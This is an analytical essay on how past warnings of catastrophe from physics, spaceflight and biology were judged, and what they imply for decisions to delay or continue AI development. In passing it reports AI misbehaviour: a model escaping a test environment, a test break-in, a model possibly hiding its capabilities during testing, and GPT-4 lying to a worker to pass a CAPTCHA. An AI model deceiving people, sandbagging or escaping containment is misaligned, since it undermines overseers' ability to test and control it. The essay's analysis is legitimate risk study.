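Like AI developers, physicists, biologists and space engineers have received warnings of disaster that nobody could prove or disprove in time. Historical records show who gave each warning, who judged it and what they did. It is fairer to judge the people who handled a warning by how honestly they examined the danger with the knowledge they had than by the outcome, because people who ignore a real danger are sometimes lucky.

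### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 about eight physicists were discussing nuclear weapons in Berkeley when one of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might cause more fusions until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the warning to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, did a first calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller was soon convinced, but still asked a colleague, Emil Konopinski, to study the problem in more detail. Bethe recalled these events in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

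Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a report of August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. A nuclear fire can spread only if the reactions produce energy faster than the hot air loses it, so they compared the two rates. When unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react far more readily than they probably do. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could heat enough air to those temperatures. They ended the report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

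Bethe (1946) gave the public a second argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and their centres are about twenty times hotter than the material around an exploding bomb, yet they burn over millions or billions of years. Bethe concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but added that any improved bomb would need its own detailed check before testing. AI developers could adopt the same rule, since an argument that one model is safe may not apply to the next.

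The popular story that the physicists calculated a small chance of destroying the world and went ahead anyway comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science quotes in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe later replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible".

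Bethe's account is more believable, because the 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss and gives no probability of disaster. But the physicists hadn't always sounded so certain. Time quotes Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, Teller spoke of an early assurance of "one in a million", which later research improved to "one in many trillions". Their remaining doubt was whether they had understood the physics correctly.

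Manhattan Project physicists handled the warning that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere well in most respects. An insider raised it, colleagues took it seriously, and they looked for ways they might be wrong. But the people who checked the calculation were also building the bomb, and the public had no say. According to Hans Bethe, even Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, never saw the calculations and went on worrying.

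### A risk estimate is only as good as its argument

Eight years after the ignition report, Los Alamos scientists seriously underestimated the yield of a different bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to release 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this as an example of how capable scientists can get a calculation wrong even when they know the stakes are high.

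One earlier warning concerned particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Moon and stars have survived them. One influential analysis for the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York put the risk from strange matter at less than two in a billion per year of operation.

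The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument that it was safe. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, the only observers left would be on intact planets, and they would conclude that the collisions were harmless. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found that the upper limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year. The mistake turned out to be harmless, but the laboratory had not known that when it switched the collider on.

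Ord and colleagues draw a general conclusion from cases like this. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report can estimate only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The probability that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Adding the probability that the argument is sound and a catastrophe still occurs brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk.

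A flaw rate of one in a thousand is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The Brookhaven argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong.

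A risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise, even though a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The formula also seems to forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works only when the action could not plausibly cause the disaster, and many AI researchers think advanced AI could.

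The formula matters much more to a developer that claims a tiny risk than to one that already puts the risk of its work at 10%. If there is a 10% chance that the developer's safety argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is (both numbers are invented), the risk is at least 0.1%, however low the estimate from that argument is.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, had a better argument for the safety of its Large Hadron Collider, because each step allowed for the possibility that the previous one was wrong. In a 2008 analysis, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first explained why any tiny black hole should evaporate at once. They then argued that any stable black holes would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would also make charged black holes, which would get stuck in the Earth or other bodies, yet those bodies have survived. Finally, they calculated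 how quickly a stable, neutral black hole could grow. Any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this approach but didn't think the report should settle the question of the collider's safety. They wanted people from outside physics to help judge it, and a "red team" to argue that the danger was real. CERN went ahead without either. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and points out that the chance of a mistake in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself. The physicists were probably right that the collider was safe, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low.

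### The engineers who had to prove the danger

On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, learned that the next morning's launch would be unusually cold. Rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold, sealed the boosters' joints. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After the coldest launch so far, with the seals at 53°F (12°C), he had found soot beyond the first seal. The forecast for this launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

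NASA's managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center didn't accept the recommendation, and one said he was "appalled" by it. When they asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he couldn't, and somebody pointed out that soot had also escaped on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour to talk among themselves, and a senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

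Lund later told the Presidential Commission investigating the accident that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, still thought 40 years later that this demand was impossible to meet, according to The Public's Radio. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, noted that five of the seals did not fail. The engineers therefore could not have proved that every seal would fail, even though their warning was right.

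Both sides had the same limited evidence about how the seals behaved in the cold. Under NASA's usual rule, weak evidence was a reason to wait, but once the engineers had to prove the danger, it became a reason to launch. Whoever sets the burden of proof can therefore decide the outcome even when everyone agrees on the facts, so it also matters who carries the burden when a developer argues that an AI model is safe.

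The Commission found other faults that a large AI company could easily have. A launch constraint imposed after earlier seal damage should have stopped the flight, but a manager at Marshall had waived it six times in a row. None of four key officials had heard about Thiokol's objections. One of them, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known the lowest safe temperature for the seals. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's management had overruled its engineers to please a major customer.

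Over the years, NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as what the Presidential Commission called "an acceptable flight risk". Each flight that returned with damaged seals seemed to be evidence that the damage was tolerable. AI developers face the same temptation to accept a known fault whenever a model escapes a test environment and does little harm.

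Managers can't cancel a launch every time an engineer is worried, and Boisjoly accepted that they had the right to overrule him. But a delay until warmer weather would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and its crew. The managers also had no new evidence that the seals worked in the cold, and had only found fault with the evidence that the seals didn't.

### Scientists who stopped

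In 1974, the molecular biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked other scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as researchers gained experience.

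The pause worked partly because the scientists stopped only particular experiments while they worked out how to do them safely. Funders could then enforce the rules. But the people who judged the risk also wanted to do the research. The epidemics they had feared never came, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was always small.

In December 2024 another group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). Many molecules in living things, such as proteins and DNA, come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. Mirror bacteria would be made entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has built them, but they could resist many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The group included two Nobel laureates, according to Think Global Health,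 and some of its members had spent years working towards the technology.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, whereas NASA's managers had put it on those who warned of danger. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, members of the group write that efforts to create mirror life should stop unless "compelling evidence" shows that the risks are acceptable. They also invited others to challenge them. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) reports that they wanted a broad conversation with policymakers and other scientists.

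This is impressive, because researchers seldom argue against their own work. But they had relatively little to lose by stopping then, because mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and no company depended on selling them. It is too early to say whether everyone will keep to the restriction, or whether mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as the scientists fear.

### How often are warnings false alarms?

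These cases are famous, so they can't show how often warnings turn out to be right. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for cases where governments had regulated a health or environmental risk that didn't exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, mostly in a few books and articles that criticised excessive caution.

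A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. Only four cases qualified.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
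| False alarm | 4 |

Four false alarms led to a ban on irradiating some foods, warning labels on saccharin, extra maize planting against a crop disease, and the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu. The swine flu campaign shows that responding to a false alarm can do real damage. After one soldier died and several others fell ill, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this.

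Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms shouldn't prevent justified precautions. Their review shows that critics often call a warning false too soon, but its figure of four false alarms out of 88 cases makes false alarms look rarer than they are. Among the 32 cases they could classify simply as real or false, one in eight was false. If all the unclear cases also proved false, the share would be more than half.

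The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. Hansen and Tickner don't count the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no regulator acted on it, but the claim led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. They also admit that some of their classifications are open to dispute. On the other hand, successful precautions can make a real danger look like a false alarm.

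Predictions of large disasters have a worse record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which did not happen. The fears about the atmosphere and the colliders also proved unfounded. A developer can reasonably conclude that experts sometimes exaggerate disasters and underestimate how well people will adapt.

Developers can learn less from the failure of every past prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be here to count one that had come true. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same gap in the Brookhaven argument. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are better evidence because people would have survived to record the ones that came true. Even then, a developer should check whether the reasons for the earlier warning resemble those for the warning about AI.

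### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bethe could calculate the danger of a bomb igniting the atmosphere because nuclei in the heated air would have less energy than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, and experiments at low energies had always confirmed the theory he relied on. Nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. So a developer can't refute a warning about AI by calculation, as Los Alamos did with the warning about the atmosphere, and the developer's critics can't calculate that disaster is certain.

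*Big bang, low bar* treats this as a difference of degree, since Boisjoly had no large trials to draw on and people who manage risks often have to rely on experts' rough judgements. That is a good reason not to ignore a warning just because it lacks a precise probability. But the difference is still large, because Boisjoly had examined used boosters of the same design, whereas AI developers can examine only systems weaker than the ones that worry their critics most.

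Competition also makes stopping harder for AI companies than it was for the biologists. The atomic bomb is a closer parallel, because the American project began partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. But according to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up by 1942, three years before the first American test. A developer that cites a race as its reason to continue should regularly check how close its rivals are.

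There is also no agreed body to judge the danger from AI. Molecular biologists could turn to the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of their research and could set conditions. NASA had a formal process for deciding whether a shuttle was ready, and after that process failed, the Commission could question everyone involved under public scrutiny. NASA then redesigned the joint and flew again. Nobody could investigate and fix the fault after an existential catastrophe, so AI developers have to investigate much smaller failures.

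## From a disputed probability to a decision

A developer that has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to decide what to do. That decision depends on how much each option would reduce the risk and what drawbacks it would have.

### A six-week delay, counted in lives

The standard way to compare such options is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In the following example, the figures for what AI and the delay would achieve are invented. Suppose a developer could delay its next model by six weeks and use the time for safety work that lowers the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save 820,000 lives in expectation.

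The delay also loses any lives the model would have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would prevent a tenth of them, a six-week delay loses about 715,000 lives (62 million × 0.1 × 6/52). The delay still saves about 105,000 more lives than it loses, but a modest change to one assumption can reverse the result.

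| Assumption changed | Lives the delay saves | Lives the delay costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 820,000 | 715,000 | Delay |
| Delay cuts the risk by only 0.005 points | 410,000 | 715,000 | Continue |
| AI would prevent a fifth of deaths | 820,000 | 1.43 million | Continue |
| Cures arrive only two weeks later | 820,000 | 238,000 | Delay |

The last row covers the possibility that clinical trials, rather than AI, limit how fast medicine advances. Bostrom himself points out that many new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach patients around the world.

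This calculation depends on how much the delay would change the probability of extinction, not on the total probability. A developer that puts the risk at 20% could refuse the delay because it thinks six weeks would achieve nothing, while another that puts the risk at 1% could accept because it has a particular fault to fix.

Counting years of life instead of lives seems to favour delay, since most people who die in any six weeks are old, while extinction would kill children too. If each victim of extinction loses 40 years and each patient whom AI saves gains ten, the delay saves about 33 million years and loses about 7 million. But Bostrom thinks superintelligence could keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The delay would then deprive the patients of about a billion years, while the people it saves from extinction could have the same treatment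 and gain 1.15 billion, so the delay would again save more years than it loses, though only slightly.

A developer also has to estimate how much postponing a training run would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay them by only two or three days. Both the benefits and the drawbacks of postponing a run could be much smaller than the length of the postponement suggests.

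### Future generations and tiny probabilities

Counting future generations changes the calculation far more. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. On that estimate, reducing the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth a trillion expected lives. This is about 1.4 million times the loss from the delay, so the assumptions about medicine no longer matter.

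The philosopher David Thorstad showed how much this depends on later centuries being safe. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he considers a world that faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. If each century that humanity survives is worth v, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) ÷ r.

At 20% a century, that comes to only four centuries. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds f × v, so even eliminating the risk for a hundred years adds just one century. If each century contains 8.2 billion lives, the six-week delay, which removes 1/2,000 of the 20%, saves 4.1 million lives instead of a trillion. The delay is still worthwhile, but it wouldn't be if AI could prevent 60% of deaths.

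To get back to a trillion, one has to argue that the present is unusually dangerous and that later centuries will be much safer. Many people who warn about AI believe this, because they expect an aligned superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Thorstad also thinks that published estimates of existential risk are often higher than the evidence supports. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that estimates tend to fall when researchers can examine a danger closely, as they can with climate change, which leaves the highest estimates for dangers that are hard to examine, such as AI. Neither this argument nor Narayanan and Kapoor's similar criticism is a reason to assume that the risk is low.

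Another objection is that an extremely improbable loss shouldn't determine a decision, however vast it is. The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, however doubtful, because the reward would be infinite. By similar logic, anyone could dictate a company's decisions by describing a large enough disaster. Häggström takes this worry seriously. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He would give that figure a lot of weight but wouldn't forbid the risk on that calculation alone.

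The probabilities in dispute are much larger than one in a million. Even the superforecasters' median, 0.38%, is nearly 4,000 times that. The objection is stronger against a small step like the six-week delay, which lowers the risk by only one in 10,000. But people wear seat belts on journeys where the risk is far smaller than that.

### Precaution and its victims

If the probabilities are too unreliable to multiply, a developer could choose whatever avoids the worst possible outcome. This is absurd as a general rule, since almost any action could end badly. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a more defensible version, with conditions from John Rawls. Avoiding the worst case makes sense if people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in something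 unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the danger must be realistic.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, many researchers think it realistic, and the surveys show that the probabilities are unreliable. Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they might give up is harder to meet, because someone dying of cancer cares a great deal about what AI might add. A halt also guarantees very little if a rival carries on. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a short delay better than a permanent ban, since a delay only postpones the gains, but they support neither unless it would make the worst case less likely.

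The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution can also cause harm. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients die while they wait for good ones, so a rule against imposing any risk would also forbid the testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

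Sunstein is right that a developer can't treat delay as harmless. But his objection still requires comparing the losses on each side, and he supports extra caution about catastrophes. Losses from delay are also easier to recover from than an existential catastrophe. If a delay proves unnecessary, the company can still release the model and learn from its mistake, although that won't help people who died because of the delay.

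### Who agreed to the risk?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who comes to a drawbridge that is opening and offers to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

Medicine has a rule for this, informed consent, but it is hard to apply to whole populations. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that giving everyone a veto would prohibit any project that affects many people, while anything less leaves individuals unable to opt out. Häggström concludes that developers need collective consent from a well-informed electorate. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

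No such vote has taken place. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. A company could hardly call that consent, though the figure covers only one country and doesn't measure views on extinction. A developer could reply that elected governments know about the warnings and have let the work continue. This gives the work some legitimacy at home but none in countries that have no say over it.

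Societies often handle imposed risks by setting limits instead of asking each person to consent. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear the risk in the wider interest of society. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

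Nuclear regulators are stricter about large accidents. The British regulator set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents at one site that kill at least 100 people, and a target of 1 in 10 million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1986 that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident.

A 1% risk of extinction over ten years gives everyone on Earth a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed each year. That is ten times the British limit for the public, and 100 times the limit for a nuclear accident with 100 deaths. To meet the nuclear limit, a developer would have to cut the ten-year risk to 0.01%. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make a similar comparison and conclude that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction is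 out of line with how people manage other risks.

The comparison isn't exact, since nuclear engineers can base their estimates on how often pumps and valves fail. But the British limit for the public already applies to activities that benefit society, so a developer can't justify exceeding it merely by pointing to AI's usefulness. The developer would have to show that the benefits are far greater than those of other activities, or that the risk would be just as high without it.

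A limit on acceptable risk also has to cover a whole development programme. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

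An article in Down To Earth gives three main reasons why companies keep developing AI despite their own warnings: the benefits, the need to build dangerous systems to study them, and the race with competitors. Each reason depends on premises that a developer can check.

Bostrom makes the fullest case about benefits. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it at once carries a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

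(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom isn't recommending such a gamble, because this model offers no chance to wait for safer AI.

His other models do. In these, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than roughly the share of people who would die that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would go well. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a year's delay must cut the risk by about two percentage points (1/40 × 80%) to be worthwhile.

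That assumption makes short delays look more harmful than they are. If one in 40 of the world's 8.2 billion people died each year, there would be 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real figure. The estimate is too high because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. At the real death rate of about 0.76%, a one-year delay needs to lower the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points.

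Even with the higher death rate, waiting is often the best choice in Bostrom's models, usually for less than ten years. The longest delays make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate speed, because a short wait is enough if it is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and allowing for this aversion to risk lengthens the delays. His overall advice is to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, so a developer that cites him in favour of speed should accept the pause as well.

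The benefit argument also assumes that the benefits require more powerful systems. Rodriguez at least partly disputes this, arguing that today's models could still transform science and medicine. A cure for ageing might well need a more powerful system, but a company can't count benefits that its current model could deliver as a reason to build the next one.

Who makes the choice also matters. Bostrom's patient decides about their own body, and Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more reason to hurry than healthy young ones. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and that a calculation limited to people now alive ignores those who care about future generations. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone defended the calculation as one component of a fuller moral view, which seems the right way to use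 it. It shows that delay does great harm, but not whether a private company may decide for everyone else.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher one. A company's leaders may therefore be attracted to a gamble that humanity as a whole should refuse.

### Must developers build dangerous systems to study them?

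Down To Earth compares advanced AI to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't fully test without going to space. The comparison depends on weaker systems being poor guides to stronger ones. This is plausible, but if it's true, developers' success in aligning today's models is little evidence that the next ones will be safe.

Developers must also be able to study the system without losing control of it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so studying a system in-house doesn't guarantee containment. Häggström adds that a clever enough model could pretend to be less capable than it is during testing. These are reasons to approach dangerous capabilities in small steps, with the strongest containment in place before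 the test begins.

Developers also have to learn these lessons before they move on to the next model. Bostrom expects safety work to progress very rapidly in the first weeks or months after the real system exists, then fairly fast for perhaps a year. A company that starts on a more capable model straight away gives up much of the time it could use to learn from the current one.

Nielsen (2025) objects in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including those who want to build terrible weapons, and that much alignment work speeds up progress towards such capabilities. If he is right, a developer could learn how to make its systems obedient and still increase the risk. The learning argument is therefore strongest for research that makes AI easier to contain without making it more capable.

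### Would a less careful rival lead otherwise?

The race argument can justify continuing even if the benefits don't outweigh the risk. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it may be better for a careful company to get there first. For the argument to hold, several things must be true:

- A rival would build the system at about the same time if the company stopped.
- The company is more careful than the rival in ways that change the outcome.
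- It would stay careful under competitive pressure.
- Its presence in the race doesn't add more danger, by speeding everyone up, than its care removes.
- By continuing, it doesn't prevent an agreement under which everybody would slow down.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existential risk is 10% if the careful company wins and 15% if its rival wins, and that each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 12.5%. If the careful company withdraws, the rival will win, but with nobody close behind it may spend longer on safety. Withdrawing is the safer choice if this lowers the rival's risk to 12%, but if that risk stays at 15%, the careful company should continue.

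A single company can usually show that its rivals would carry on if it paused, but a country has more room to pause. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States could pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Whether careful development changes the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment is. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes calls for safety-minded companies to stop on their own, because the race might go ahead without them. He thinks a really good version of the plan to proceed carefully would have at least a 90% chance of working. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, which also quotes another critic, Oliver Habryka. Habryka finds it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. If alignment is that hard, every company will fail to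 solve it, and it hardly matters which one is first.

Competition may also weaken the caution that was supposed to justify taking part. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Amodei responds to the worry about speeding everyone up in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by describing a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. In *On Dario’s Second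 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that if a company can set an example from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify the extra speed.

The most damaging objection to the race argument is that every competitor can use it. Each company can believe it is the most careful, although at most one can be right. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his own participation by saying that the race would happen without him. Each company then treats the others' decisions as fixed even though its own decisions influence them, and all of them can end up running a risk that none would have chosen.

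People who rely on the race argument should want an agreement that covers everyone, because it would remove the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who answer each proposal for a mutual pause by explaining why a one-sided pause would fail. There are better reasons to doubt that countries would agree to a mutual pause. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader argued that predictions that work would move elsewhere wrongly assume arms control is impossible, and another replied that leaders of several powerful countries speak of AI as a strategic necessity. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Donald Trump and the Chinese side rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026.

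A developer can show whether the race is its real reason for not pausing by saying what it would do if the race ended. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would welcome an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If not, Anthropic's case rests on the benefits and its confidence in safety rather than on the race. Amodei promises that the company would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would find out, and the promise would be more credible if Anthropic named the evidence that would change its mind.

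### What is extra time for?

A delay lowers the risk only if people use the time well. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have "made little sense". He argued that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from current models.

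The timing of a pause matters. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. Davidson, a researcher who supports preparing for an international pause, tentatively preferred pausing in two years to pausing immediately.

But the organisers of the 2023 letter had said that during the six months, AI laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety protocols and developers should work with policymakers on regulation. Neither task required a more capable model. In July 2026 the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI deliberately, according to the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Starting on those tools earlier would have been useful, though people could also have built them without a pause.

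The comparison with bacteria also understates what the models of 2023 could do. GPT-4 had already lied to a worker to get past a CAPTCHA. Häggström notes that OpenAI released it with a technical report calling for further research into risks such as the model copying itself and gathering resources. Researchers might have answered some of those questions in six months.

Amodei's argument can always justify postponing a slowdown, because later models will always be more informative than current ones. A developer that uses it should say which capabilities would make a slowdown worthwhile. Amodei now says AI has reached that point. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he has in mind: running AI companies more reliably, improving alignment, understanding what happens inside models, and testing them for longer.

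He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Both could be right, since a fall from 10% to 3% would be a great improvement but would still leave a risk that no nuclear regulator would accept. Before delaying a model, a developer should write down which problems it expects to solve and how it will know it has solved them.

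### How much credence each step needs

A step is worth taking, on expected lives alone, when the credence p is higher than

C ÷ (f × 8.2 billion),

where C is the number of lives the step costs and f is the share of the risk it removes. Money spent on research has a cost in lives too, because it could have gone elsewhere. The table uses a strict comparison: GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones save a life for roughly $5,000, so $1 billion could save about 200,000 people. The shares of risk removed are invented, and except in the last row, AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths.

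| Step | Cost in lives | Share of risk removed | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of safety research | 200,000 | 1% | 0.24% |
| Six-week delay, time well used | 715,000 | 1% | 0.9% |
| Six-week delay, time mostly wasted | 715,000 | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| Ten-year worldwide halt | 62 million | 50% | 1.5% |
| Ten-year worldwide halt, if AI would prevent half of all deaths | 310 million | 50% | 7.6% |

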